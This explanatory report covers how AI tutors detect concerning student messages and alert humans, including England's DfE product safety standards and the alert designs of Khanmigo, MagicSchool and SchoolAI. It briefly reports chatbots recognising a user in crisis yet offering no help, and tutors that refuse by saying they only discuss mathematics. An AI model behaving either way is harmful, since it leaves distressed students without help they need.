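# When an AI tutor should alert a human: sensitive student requests and the design of handoffs

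## What happens when a student tells an AI tutor something serious

An AI tutor is a chatbot, supplied by a school, a company or a parent, that helps students with schoolwork. Most of what students type to it concerns the work, but they also mention self-harm, abuse at home, a wish to hurt someone, an illness, trouble with the law or sympathy for an extremist group. The software or its owner then has to decide whether to tell a person. Escalation is the decision to bring a human into a matter that the software would otherwise handle alone. The handoff is the whole transfer from software to human, including who receives the news, how soon, with what information, and what the student hears about it.

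In an invented example, a fifteen-year-old solving simultaneous equations with a mathematics tutor gets the third in a row wrong and types, "I can't do this, I don't want to be here any more." The student may want to get out of the homework or may want to die. A friend in the next seat would look up and know which, or at least ask, but the tutor has only one line of text to go on.

### Five possible outcomes

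The tutor can carry on teaching by saying that these problems are hard and offering a smaller first step. That is what a student who is sick of algebra needs, but a suicidal student would also get help with algebra, and nobody else would find out what the student said.

General-purpose chatbots, on which many tutors run, fairly often recognize a user's distress without directing them to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME on a test by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI had 19 clinicians and crisis counselors write 718 dialogues in which a person in crisis contacts a chatbot, then ran 25 models on them. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models identified the distress but offered no helpline or other resource, according to *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people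 in crisis*, UA.News' summary of the TIME article. A supplier could not have fixed these failures by buying better detection, because the models had already detected the distress.

Signposting is the next step up. The tutor answers and adds a helpline number, or suggests talking to a trusted adult, without telling anyone else. The bored student sees one unneeded line of text, and the other student keeps their privacy. However, the student who needs help has to make the call and may be in no state to do so. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US text-message crisis service, told TIME that people have already come to the service because a chatbot mentioned it, but that nobody yet knows how well such referrals work.

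An AI tutor's answers may also get worse as a student's problem becomes more serious. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026) describes a test in which four chatbots, all since superseded, talked with simulated adolescents. Their replies covered more of the recommendations in clinical guidelines when the symptoms were moderate than when they were severe.

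A tutor can also refuse, replying that it can only discuss mathematics. This protects the supplier from giving bad advice about suicide, but it is hard to think of a student it helps. A student who wrote the message out of boredom is annoyed, and one who meant it learns that the tutor was the wrong place to say it.

The software can instead flag the message as possibly concerning and alert a designated human, whom the school or family named in advance. The lesson may continue in the meantime. How useful the alert is depends on how soon that person sees it. An alert sent to a teacher at 10:40 in the morning can bring somebody to the student's desk within a minute, but one sent at 11 at night may sit unread until registration.

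Finally, the tutor can hold its reply until a person has read the message and written or approved an answer. The student then hears from somebody with judgment, but this requires a person on duty, and a student who typed that sentence and gets no reply may close the window.

Suppliers can combine most of these. Within a few seconds, a tutor can show a helpline number, alert a counselor and ask the student what they meant. Asking ("do you mean the homework, or things in general?") seems underrated. If the student answers honestly, it would separate the two readings better than any software analysis of the original sentence.

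### How software produces a flag

The simplest method is a keyword list, which flags any message containing a listed word or phrase. A list that holds "suicide", "kill myself" and "cutting" misses the sentence in the example. If the supplier adds "don't want to be here", the list catches the sentence but also flags every student who types it out of boredom. Lists also flag schoolwork that mentions suicide, such as essays on *Romeo and Juliet*. They miss misspellings, slang that students coin to get round them, and any language nobody thought to include.

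A classifier is a model that sorts messages into categories such as self-harm, violence or neither. Developers train it on many examples that people have labelled, and it then gives each new message a score for each category, such as 0.62 for self-harm. The supplier sets a threshold, and any score above it produces a flag. A classifier catches wordings that a keyword list would miss, but it does worse on writing unlike its training examples, such as a twelve-year-old's spelling when the examples came from adults. If it scores one message at a time, it also misses what a student spreads over several. A student might write "My uncle is staying again," then "Can we do this really late tonight?" and then "I don't like it when he's here," and none of these messages would score high alone.

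A language model that reads the whole conversation can put the three together. The developer gives it written instructions about what counts as a concern, and it returns a verdict, often with a reason that a person can check. In the example, it would have the three wrong answers and perhaps a joke from five minutes earlier. It would not have last week's session unless the supplier stores that and feeds it in, and it would not have anything the student told a different chatbot. Its verdict on the same conversation can differ from one run to the next, and a student may avoid a flag by adding that it is all for a story. The model may also do worse in long conversations. Scale AI found this in the 25 models it tested, but that result concerns the models' replies to the user, and a separate flagging model might behave differently. Reading the whole conversation also costs more and takes longer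 than matching words.

In practice a supplier can chain these methods. A list or classifier that needs little computing power picks out doubtful messages, a language model looks at those, and then a person checks what remains (human review) before the final recipient gets an alert. Later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover a message that an earlier stage did not flag, so the first filter limits what the whole chain can catch.

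### Missed concerns and false alarms

There are two ways to get it wrong. A missed concern is a message from a student in real trouble that raises no flag. A false alarm is an alert that the human who checks it judges to need no action. Four fractions describe how often each happens:

- Sensitivity = real concerns flagged ÷ all real concerns
- Specificity = harmless messages left alone ÷ all harmless messages
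- Precision = alerts about real concerns ÷ all alerts
- Base rate = messages with a real concern ÷ all messages

Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, describes a published test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thinking. If the banner counts as a flag, sensitivity was 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%. The example shows how to calculate sensitivity, but it is weak evidence about chatbots in general because the test had only 14 cases and an app maker chose it for its website.

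A supplier who lowers a classifier's threshold catches more students in trouble (higher sensitivity) but also flags more students who are merely fed up (lower specificity). Improving both requires a better classifier or more information about the student.

The person receiving alerts notices precision, the share of alerts that flag a real concern. Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the software. When real concerns are rare, there are so many more harmless messages that flagging even a small fraction of them can produce false alerts that far outnumber the correct ones. A supplier can honestly advertise high sensitivity and high specificity, and the school can still find that most of its alerts are false, as staff in Lawrence, Kansas, found with a monitoring system.

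Precision is also easier to measure than sensitivity, because somebody looks at every alert and a school can work out the figure from its own records. The thousands of messages that raised no flag don't get reviewed, so a missed concern comes to light after something has happened, if at all. A supplier that claims a figure for sensitivity should have to explain how it found the concerns it missed.

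### How many students confide in chatbots

Students are increasingly likely to be using a chatbot when something goes wrong. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before asking a trusted adult (Prothero, 2026, *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*).

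It is less clear how many students bring up personal matters with AI, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of 1,030 US high school students for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. Asked about the 2024–25 school year, 42% said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support, 43% for relationship advice and 37% for help with a medical issue, compared with 64% for tutoring or feedback on a subject. Including friends inflates all of these figures, since several classmates can report the same user.

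The best figure for students' own use comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, for which McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In the team's previous survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, conducted in February and March 2025 with slightly different wording, the figure was 13.1%, so the share seems to be rising quickly.

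Other surveys have found both lower and higher figures. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of US teenagers had used chatbots for advice or emotional support, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The share was far higher in a survey of more than 5,000 tweens and teens by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that 58% use chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turn to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. That wording covers a lot of ordinary exam nerves. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. A classifier would have to avoid flagging him while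 still flagging the student in the mathematics example.

The lowest figure comes from England, where 2.7% of the 24,132 students in the OxWell survey had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year, according to UA.News' *63% of teens who sought AI support wanted additional help*. The survey ran from February to May 2025. The students' average age was 14, most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the researchers did not pick them at random. Use was markedly higher among vulnerable young people, as Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) also reports. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports a higher figure at university age, 34% in a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24.

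These figures count students, but a flagging system works on messages, so none of them is a base rate for such a system. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, only about one respondent in twelve asked for such advice monthly or more often, which suggests that serious messages are a small fraction of what students type, even if a larger share of students sometimes write them. The surveys also do not single out AI tutors. The closest finding, from Laird and colleagues, is that 31% of students who have personal conversations with AI do so on a device, tool or software that their school provides, which will include some use of ChatGPT on school laptops.

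The case for alerts rests largely on another result from McBain and colleagues. Among those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Students who keep their chatbot use secret can still have other help. In the English data, 92.1% of the students who used AI for support also had help from some other source, and 46.1% had used formal services within the year. Many alerts will therefore concern a student whom some adult already knows to be struggling. But about one in six of the English AI users had no offline support, and for them an alert might be the first time any adult learned of the problem.

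Alerts may also change what students type. In interviews with some of the 27 computing students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), a few described a supposed AI tutor as a lower-pressure place to ask for help. A tutor could lose that advantage if students knew it reported what they typed.

### Who can receive the alert

Suppliers often sort flags into levels of urgency, called severity tiers, which determine who gets the alert and how quickly. The choice of recipient matters because each recipient can do something the others cannot.

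The police can go to an address at two in the morning and get in, but of everyone who might receive an alert, they are also the ones whose mistakes harm a student most. Laird told NPR, in WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, that software that monitors school-issued devices has in some cases led to false alarms and even students' arrests. That software covers much more than tutoring, but an officer acting on an AI tutor's alert can make the same mistake.

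A reviewer at the company can read messages at any hour and discard obvious false alarms before they reach a school. But the reviewer has never met the student and may know only the student's account name.

Parents may well be the right people to tell about the sentence in the example, because they are in the house and can sit up with the child, lock away the medicines and see a doctor in the morning. But if the student had written about a father's violence, an automatic alert to the parents would warn the father.

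In an English school or college, the Designated Safeguarding Lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, can compare the message with earlier concerns about the same student and bring in outside services. A school counselor can judge how serious the risk is and, if there is time, keep seeing the student for months. Sparks (2026) reported in *Dealing With Students' Mental Health Is Exacerbating Teachers' Own Challenges* that counselors and psychologists in most US schools have up to twice the recommended number of students. An alert to a counselor may therefore have to wait.

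The teacher knows whether this student says such things before every test or has never said anything like it, so no one else can interpret an ambiguous sentence as quickly. But RAND's *Teachers Spend Eight Hours a Week Supporting Student Well-Being* (2026), based on a survey of 829 US public school teachers, found that they already spend 17% of their working hours on students' behavior and mental health. Half of them said this work had become harder since fall 2024. Elizabeth Steiner, one of the researchers, said that counselors, social workers and community services provide help that teachers cannot give on their own. A teacher is therefore a good person to read an alert first, but should be able to pass it on to others.

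Few teachers have had training closely related to responding to an AI tutor's alert. Among the 806 teachers whom Laird and colleagues surveyed, 48% had received some training or information about AI from their school, and 11% said that it covered how to respond if a student's AI use seemed to be harming their well-being. A year later, four in ten teachers still reported no training at all, according to Rubin's November 2026 EdSurge article, *Survey*. The 11% does not count teachers who learned how to handle a disclosure in ordinary child-protection training. A disclosure is a student's statement that someone has harmed them, that they are at risk or that they may harm someone. But a student who makes a disclosure to a teacher has usually chosen that teacher. After an alert from an AI mathematics tutor, the teacher has to start a conversation that the student did not ask for, and may first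 have to explain how they know.

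## England's product safety standards: what a tutor must detect and whom it must tell

The Department for Education, the ministry responsible for schools in England, has set out when an AI tutor should alert someone and whom it should alert. Its *Generative AI* (2025) listed "product safety expectations". On 19 January 2026 the Department replaced this with *Generative AI* (2026), a longer list of "product safety standards". The standards cover generative AI products that suppliers market or make available for use in education, and the Department gives personal tutors as an example. They probably don't cover a tutor that a parent buys for use at home, which also has no safeguarding lead to alert.

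### How far the standards bind anyone

The standards are guidance. The Department for Education mostly writes "should" and "we expect", with an occasional "must", and sets no penalty for a supplier that falls short. Many tutors run on a model that another company built, and the department makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring that the model meets the standards too.

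The laws that the Department lists beside the standards do bind suppliers, but they mostly concern harmful content and personal data. The Online Safety Act, for instance, applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. A mathematics tutor that does neither seems to fall outside it. The law firm Stone King reports in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, a note to schools, that the 2026 update made no substantive change to the legal requirements.

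Schools have a firmer obligation under *Keeping Children Safe in Education* (KCSIE), the statutory guidance on child protection that the Department reissues each year. They must "have regard" to it, which in practice means following it unless they have a good reason not to. Paragraph 177 of the 2026 edition, in force since 1 September, refers schools to the product guidance for help applying their filtering and monitoring duties to generative AI. Eduverse's *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*, a summary for education technology vendors, notes that Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, inspects against KCSIE, but that KCSIE applies to vendors only through their contracts. A school that buys a tutor with no alerts may therefore have to justify the purchase to an inspector, while the supplier is accountable only to the school.

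In that paragraph, the Department mistakenly cites the product guidance by its old title, "expectations", as quoted in *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, a briefing by the online safety charity SWGfL. This is probably a leftover, because the Department published the standards on the same web page as the expectations, according to govdiff (2026), a record of changes to government pages. But a school working from a saved copy of the 2025 text would find nothing in it about the Designated Safeguarding Lead (DSL) or mental health.

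KCSIE 2026 does not create a completely new safeguarding duty for AI, according to Peters (2026) in *KCSIE 2026*. It does require schools to review their filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year. A senior leader carries out the review with support from the DSL and IT staff, according to SWGfL, and it must explicitly consider how the school uses generative AI, according to HCR Law's briefing *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*. During the review, the school could also type a worrying test message into the tutor and check whether the DSL is alerted.

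### What should raise a flag

In 2025 the Department for Education already expected products to alert "local supervisors" when a student tried to reach harmful content or made a possible safeguarding disclosure. It did not say how the software would know whom to contact, and said it did not prescribe specific approaches. In 2026 it dropped that sentence and became much more specific. It added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Most of the new triggers are in the standards on emotional and social development and on mental health.

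| Trigger | What the software needs to see | Response in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching harmful content, or trying to | One message | Alert local supervisors; signpost the student to support; explain any block |
| Disclosure of a possible safeguarding issue | One message | Alert local supervisors |
| Mention of suicide or self-harm | One message | A tiered response, from signposting to a flag to the DSL |
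| Mention of a mental health condition | One message | The same tiered response |
| Isolation phrase, such as "no one will help" | One message | The same tiered response |
| Negative emotional cues in language or behavior | One message or several | The same tiered response |
| Sudden escalation in help-seeking | A pattern of use | The same tiered response |
| Spike in night-time use | A pattern of use | The same tiered response |
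| Repeated refusal to end sessions | A pattern of use | The same tiered response |
| Signs of emotional dependence, such as repeated greetings, very long chats or repeated personal disclosures | A pattern of use | Notify the DSL |

A tutor can detect the word "suicide" in a single message, but to detect a spike in night-time use it has to compare this week with earlier weeks, so the supplier has to keep a record of when each student logs on.

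Watching patterns is worthwhile because it doesn't depend on the student finding the right words. If the student who was uneasy about a visiting uncle also started logging on at midnight and kept refusing to end the session, the software would have two more signs that something was wrong.

Ordinary students produce the same patterns. Night-time use goes up before exams, and a student who shares a bedroom with two small brothers may only get work done after they are asleep. The Department for Education gives no threshold for any of these patterns and cites no research to support them, so each supplier has to decide what counts as a spike. Suppose 1,000 students use a tutor, one of them is in crisis in a given week, and the supplier sets the threshold so that only 2% of the others cross it. The DSL would get about 20 false alarms that week and at most one real concern, a precision of about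 5% at best. These numbers are invented, but 2% is not a pessimistic guess. It would make more sense for night-time use to raise the urgency of an already worrying message than to trigger an alert by itself, and the standards allow this.

The list covers other student disclosures less fully. A threat to hurt a classmate, an illness or an arrest leads to an alert only if the supplier treats it as a possible safeguarding issue, and the standards don't define that term. KCSIE helps a little because its 2026 edition has a new paragraph on children with medical conditions, although many consultation respondents wanted more on when a condition becomes a safeguarding matter, according to the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026). England has a separate referral duty for students drawn to extremism.

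### From the flag to the safeguarding lead

When a school sets up the product, it enters the contact details of its designated safeguarding lead, or an equivalent person, and the supplier confirms them before activating the product. The supplier uses those details for high-risk alerts and lets the school change them easily. This is probably the most useful part of the standards, because an alert is useless if it goes to someone who has left the school. The Department for Education wants the details to stay current but doesn't ask for a regular check, so a sensible supplier would ask the school to reconfirm them every September.

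The DSL is a reasonable choice of recipient. According to SWGfL, KCSIE 2026 requires the DSL's job description to explicitly include understanding the school's filtering and monitoring systems. However, the standards provide for only one safeguarding contact. They do not require a deputy for when the DSL is absent, or another recipient for disclosures about the DSL. The "local supervisor" who receives other alerts could well be the class teacher, even though some disclosures will be about that teacher.

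The supplier mostly decides how strongly a tutor should respond. When the tutor detects distress, it should follow "an appropriate pathway", with tiers that run from "soft signposting" to a flag for the DSL. The Department for Education does not specify which triggers call for which tier, and it does not define "high-risk". Read literally, the standards may require a notice to the DSL about a student who keeps greeting the tutor and chatting for hours, while a student who mentions suicide might get only a link to a support page. The Department almost certainly did not intend that. A supplier should treat any mention of suicide that is plausibly about the student as a safeguarding disclosure and send it to the DSL as high-risk.

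The student always gets a reply directing them to human help, which can mean teachers, family, peers or crisis services. The Department also wants the language to be "non-validating and non-pathologising". Presumably the tutor should neither agree that everything is hopeless nor suggest a diagnosis. But a student who types that her stepfather hits her needs to hear that somebody takes it seriously, and a supplier who applied "non-validating" mechanically could produce a very cold reply. Telling her to talk to her family would also be bad advice. The supplier has to match the human help to the disclosure, so it can't rely on a fixed message.

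The standards don't require the tutor to tell students when it has sent an alert about them. Suppliers must give a privacy notice in age-appropriate language at regular intervals, and the Department points them to the data protection regulator's children's code, under which it should be clear to children if someone is monitoring them. A student may therefore read in September that the tutor reports some messages, but learn that it has reported theirs only when the DSL comes to their classroom in February.

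### Where the standards pull in different directions

High-risk alerts should reach the DSL "within an agreed timescale". The Department for Education sets no maximum and does not say who agrees the timescale, though presumably the school and the supplier do. The timescale also covers only sending the alert. Software can send an email in a second, so the limit matters mainly if a person reviews the flag first. The longer wait is usually for someone to read the alert. One sent promptly at 11 on a Friday night may go unread until Monday, even though the supplier has met its agreement. Night-time triggers will tend to produce alerts at these hours. The school needs a limit on how long an alert can go unread, and a named person to be phoned when that time runs out.

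Another standard could make that Friday night worse. To discourage overuse, the Department wants products to have hard time limits. When a student reaches one, the product ends the session and blocks further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. The standard makes no exception for a student who is halfway through a disclosure. A supplier could add one, or at least leave a crisis number on the locked screen, but surprisingly the Department didn't ask for either.

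References to depression, anxiety, psychosis, delusion and paranoia all count as signs of distress. Taken literally, that covers much of any psychology course. The Department for Education asks suppliers to consider the context of the conversation when filtering, but it does not repeat this for detecting distress. A student who writes, "I have anxiety, can we go slower?" is a harder case. This is a sensible thing to tell a tutor, but if the tutor answers with a support page every time, the student will stop mentioning it. Slowing down and pointing the student to support once is probably enough.

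Needless flags can also cause problems after the DSL has dismissed them, if they stay on file. Under the 2026 changes to KCSIE, a DSL should pass on to a student's next school any information suggesting that the student may be a risk to themselves or others. A badly judged flag could therefore follow a student to a new school. Respondents to the consultation warned the Department for Education that large or unstructured records may hide the key risks, and an AI tutor that logs every mention of anxiety would easily create such records.

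The standards say that a product should not prompt students to talk about personal or emotional matters, but should monitor when they do. A good teacher likewise notices such things without prying, and a tutor that invited confidences would encourage the emotional dependence that the Department is trying to prevent. The rule causes problems when a message is ambiguous, like the one from the student who didn't want to be here any more. A cautious supplier could easily read the standards as forbidding the tutor to ask what the student meant. Its tutor would then have to either ignore the message or flag it to the DSL, when one follow-up question might have cleared it up. The Department could fix this by expressly allowing a short safety question.

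Privacy causes a similar difficulty. Teachers should get regular data on each student's level of personal and emotional engagement with the product, but not what the student typed. A DSL who receives an alert needs to read an ambiguous sentence to judge it, and preferably the ten messages before it. The Department for Education doesn't specify what an alert should contain. The obvious arrangement is to show teachers only the level of engagement and let the DSL read the messages. That would fit the Department's demands that suppliers store the minimum data necessary and restrict access to authorised staff. But even the level of engagement can reveal something private. A teacher who reads that a named student had nine personal exchanges with the software last week, most of them after midnight, won't know whether they were about a breakup or abuse, and may feel obliged to ask.

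The standards are weakest on errors. Suppliers should test their products sufficiently with a realistic range of users and back any claims with "robust and transparent evidence", but they don't have to report how many alerts were false alarms or how many concerns the product missed in testing. Suppliers should also publish a mental health crisis protocol. A school choosing between two tutors could ask each supplier for this protocol and for the share of the product's alerts in other schools that were correct. A supplier that can't provide that figure probably hasn't tracked it.

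### Reactions from suppliers, schools and students

Nine days after the update, the supplier Teachmate (2026) published a table setting out how it met each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the Department develop the standards. The table offers limited evidence on alerts and mental health, because those standards are for products that learners use and Teachmate describes its platform as teacher-facing.

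Schools could comment when the Department consulted on KCSIE 2026 between February and April, although the questions concerned the wording of KCSIE, not the product standards. Of those who answered, 64% supported including references to the Department's AI policy and resources, and 5% opposed it. Fewer (35%) said the addition gave sufficient clarity and support for managing the risks, while 23% said it did not, and the rest had no opinion or thought the question did not apply to them. Some respondents found the text too high-level and too dependent on links to other documents. Others wanted clearer accountability and more training, or worried that schools would use AI as a substitute for pastoral support.

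The Department for Education replied that KCSIE would continue to refer to its AI policy and resources, alongside the product safety standards, and that it would keep the guidance under review. This probably didn't satisfy the people who had complained about being sent to other documents. The reply also does little to resolve the question of accountability, since the standards are addressed to suppliers and KCSIE to schools, and neither establishes who is at fault when an alert is sent on time and nobody reads it.

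Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) describes a series of discussions through which students' views went into the standards. The group, which campaigns for the public to have a say over how organizations use data, was pleased that the update closely matched what students had said, but thought the real test was whether suppliers and schools could put it into practice. The students wanted proof that a tool was safe, accurate and fair before a school deployed it, and they expected the government to give that assurance. The standards don't provide for this, because suppliers test their own products.

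The Department is now working with Oxford's education department on an online collection of examples showing what the standards look like in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined scenarios and product concepts. The examples could settle some of the open points, for instance by showing an acceptable reply to an ambiguous message or what a DSL should see in an alert. A school will still have to test its own tutor to find out whether it sends the alert.

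## Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI: alerts to teachers and administrators

England's standards describe what a supplier should do. Three American products, Khanmigo, MagicSchool and SchoolAI, already alert adults automatically, and their help pages explain who gets the alerts. The same message from a student can go to one teacher, six teachers, a district office or a parent, depending on the product and on settings that an administrator may never have opened.

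Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a nonprofit best known for its free online lessons. Students get it through their school district or their parents. Teachers use MagicSchool and SchoolAI to open chatbots for their classes. These chats are called rooms in MagicSchool and Spaces in SchoolAI. SchoolAI also offers Sidekick, a chat assistant that students can use outside a Space.

The main descriptions of the alerts are MagicSchool's *Student Moderations*, SchoolAI's *Student Safety* and Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, and all three are undated. SchoolAI's *Understanding District-Wide Alert Reports* is recent, since it refers to data from 1 July 2026 onwards. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* contains screenshots from 29 May 2025, so some of its details may be out of date.

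| | MagicSchool | SchoolAI | Khanmigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main help page | None | None | None |
| Categories | Urgent: self-harm now or in the past, specific threats, violent ideation, distress. Flagged: hate speech, sexual content, abusive language, cheating, illegal content, manipulating the software, personal data, spam, off-topic use | Safety and well-being (self-harm, mental health); threats of violence; sensitive or inappropriate content | Profanity; violence, threats and references to harm; sexual or mature content; self-harm; bullying, harassment and hate speech |
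| Severity tiers | Two, which the district cannot change | None: every alert is "critical" | Two, but alerts to teachers look the same in both |
| Recipients | The teacher, plus school or district staff whom administrators choose | The teacher who launched the Space, plus anyone the district adds for that category | The teacher who set the assignment, or the primary teachers of all synced classes; administrators if the district opted in; the parent on a family account |
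| Hours | Rooms can stay open day and night, and alerts go out at any hour | Some districts can close Sidekick outside set hours | No closing hours described; a daily limit on use |
| What the student sees | A reply that may include sources of help, or a message that the district wrote | An empathetic reply suggesting a trusted adult | A general notice that adults can read the chats |

### How each product ranks a concern

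MagicSchool divides its alerts into urgent ones, which a counselor or administrator should deal with promptly, and flagged ones, which a teacher can look at when there is time. Thoughts of self-harm and any mention of past self-harm are urgent. So are threats that include a target, a method or a timeline, and angry talk of violence without any plan. The last urgent category is distress, which covers hopelessness, persistent sadness and withdrawal. The flagged list is longer and mostly covers misbehavior, including minor cases such as mashing the keyboard.

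Requests for the AI to do an assignment, one item on the flagged list, could easily outnumber everything else on it. Securly, which sells filtering and monitoring software to schools, reports in *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) that its software turned away at least one prompt in 486,744 student chats, and that 92.8% of those chats were attempts to get schoolwork done. Separating the tiers prevents a teacher from missing a message about self-harm among the many schoolwork requests, which could happen if all alerts arrived in a single stream.

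Before sending an alert, MagicSchool's software checks whether the student is expressing something personal or analyzing something for an assignment. It also takes into account the tool, the assignment and the conversation so far. An essay about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* should therefore not trigger an alert unless the student starts writing about their own feelings. "This homework is killing me" should not trigger one either.

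The distinction is less useful when the assignment is personal. Suppose a student asks for help with a college application essay about how she stopped harming herself two years ago. She is doing schoolwork and making a disclosure at the same time, and MagicSchool lists recovery language as a reason for an urgent alert. Her counselor may well want to know, but she could be called out of class over something she was proud of. A lower tier would suit an old episode better, but MagicSchool's flagged tier has no category for mild or past distress. That gap also affects the student who says they can't do the algebra and don't want to be here any more. The software either classifies the sentence as frustration with homework and alerts nobody, or classifies it as hopelessness and sends an urgent alert.

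SchoolAI calls every alert a Critical Alert, whether a student has mentioned self-harm or sworn at the chatbot. However, administrators can choose separate email recipients for each of its three alert categories. Recipients can be the student's teachers, the organization's administrators or any other address the administrator enters. A district could send well-being alerts to the counselor, threats to the principal and alerts about swearing to the teacher. This would serve much of the purpose of severity tiers, but only in districts that set it up.

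Since 16 April 2026, SchoolAI's reports for districts have also had a fourth category, "Other". The routing settings list only three, so a district should ask who receives emails about the fourth.

Khanmigo has two tiers of alerts. Standard alerts, about things like profanity or light bullying, go to teachers. Upper-tier alerts also go to administrators, but only those the district has added to a list, which starts out empty. England's standards, by contrast, require the supplier to confirm a safeguarding contact before it activates the product.

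Khan Academy calls the upper tier "high-severity", but a message enters it by getting a high-confidence score from OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful content. The score measures the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the risk. A student who types a lurid threat as a joke may score higher than one who writes that he doesn't want to be here any more, because the threat's wording makes its category clearer. The second message would then go only to a teacher, or not be flagged.

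Khan Academy clearly labels serious alerts in emails to administrators but sends teachers every alert in the same format, so teachers can't tell the tiers apart when they open their inbox. A teacher who has opened thirty alerts about swearing will probably not rush to open the next one. This may be the worst design choice in any of the three products, and it should be among the easiest to fix, since administrators already get the label.

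### Too many alerts or too few

SchoolAI deliberately over-reports because it considers missing a real concern far worse than flagging a harmless conversation. MagicSchool's staff instead put precision first, arguing that teachers who get too many alerts about normal conversations stop treating alerts as a sign of a problem. They make this argument in *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, an undated interview published by Anthropic, whose model MagicSchool uses.

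Both are right about the error they worry about, so the answer depends on how many alerts the recipients can read. SchoolAI illustrates its report with a district where 1.1% of 75,733 chat messages, or about 830, had an alert. If each alert takes three minutes to open, read in context and dismiss, the total is more than 40 hours of staff time. The district may not be real, and the example doesn't give the period, but it shows that even a rate of about 1% can create a lot of reading. A district that wants over-alerting needs to pay for those hours. Otherwise people will stop reading the alerts, and the software's extra caution will be lost.

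SchoolAI recommends that district leaders look at the percentage of messages flagged rather than the raw number of alerts. This is sensible for comparing large and small schools, but it doesn't show how many alerts were about real concerns. Staff can dismiss an alert in SchoolAI and report that a flagged conversation was fine. If they did this consistently, a district could work out what share of its alerts were about real concerns.

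MagicSchool has tried to reduce false alarms by adding a second check. It previously relied on ready-made moderation services, which did not handle the way students write about distress well. It now also sends student messages to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast language model from Anthropic, with instructions to look only for self-harm and mental distress. If this model or one of the other tools flags a message, the teacher gets an alert. The company says false positives for these concerns fell threefold.

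MagicSchool doesn't say what share of alerts were false to begin with. If 90 of every 100 had been false, cutting the false ones to a third would leave 30 false alarms for every 10 real concerns, so most alerts would still be false. The company also doesn't say how many concerns the new system misses. Its staff don't quite agree on how well the old one worked. Chris Rohlfs, a data scientist there, said it had been consistently effective at identifying real signals, while Keanon O'Keefe, the product manager, said they had been fighting false negatives as well as false positives.

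MagicSchool checks 8 to 10 million student messages a month. If it wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, it would raise 800 to 1,000 false alarms a month, which is very few across the 13,000 schools and districts it supports. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, as a system that leans towards over-alerting might, it would raise 80,000 to 100,000.

None of the three suppliers describes having a person check a flag before the teacher is alerted. Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* says that people review flagged conversations, but presents this as a way to improve accuracy over time. A machine-written summary of AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, a webinar with Khan Academy's chief learning officer, also mentions manual review by the support team alongside automatic emails. False alarms therefore seem to go straight to teachers, who have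 to identify them themselves.

Teachers nonetheless seem to want alerts. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, interviewed 27 middle school teachers who had just built chatbots for their own lessons. One said the alert would be "our go-to" because teachers wouldn't have to check every student's chat. Another warned that parents might not want a teacher watching their child all the time. Relying on alerts partly addresses this privacy concern, since teachers then leave most chats unread.

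### Concerns that no list names

None of the three products lists medical advice, legal advice, extremist content or disclosures of abuse among its alert categories. Abuse is the most surprising omission. MagicSchool has a category called "abusive or derogatory language", but it covers students who insult a named person. A student who writes that her stepfather hits her has not insulted or threatened anyone, and she may not sound hopeless.

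The software may still send an alert about her. Khanmigo flags "references to harm". In a company blog post of 11 April 2025, *How SchoolAI protects students with real-time safety monitoring*, Roberts (2025) gives sadness and bullying as examples of what triggers an alert. SchoolAI's category for "highly sensitive topics" could also cover abuse. But a school can't tell from these lists whether the software would flag her case, and the student who was uneasy about a visiting uncle gave it even less to detect.

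A disclosure of sexual abuse could also be misclassified as inappropriate content, because the student may have to use explicit words and all three products treat explicit sexual language as inappropriate. In MagicSchool, the disclosure would then become a flagged alert, which is for policy concerns and can wait. SchoolAI might send it to whoever handles profanity. A district could test how each classifier treats a victim's account by typing in an invented one.

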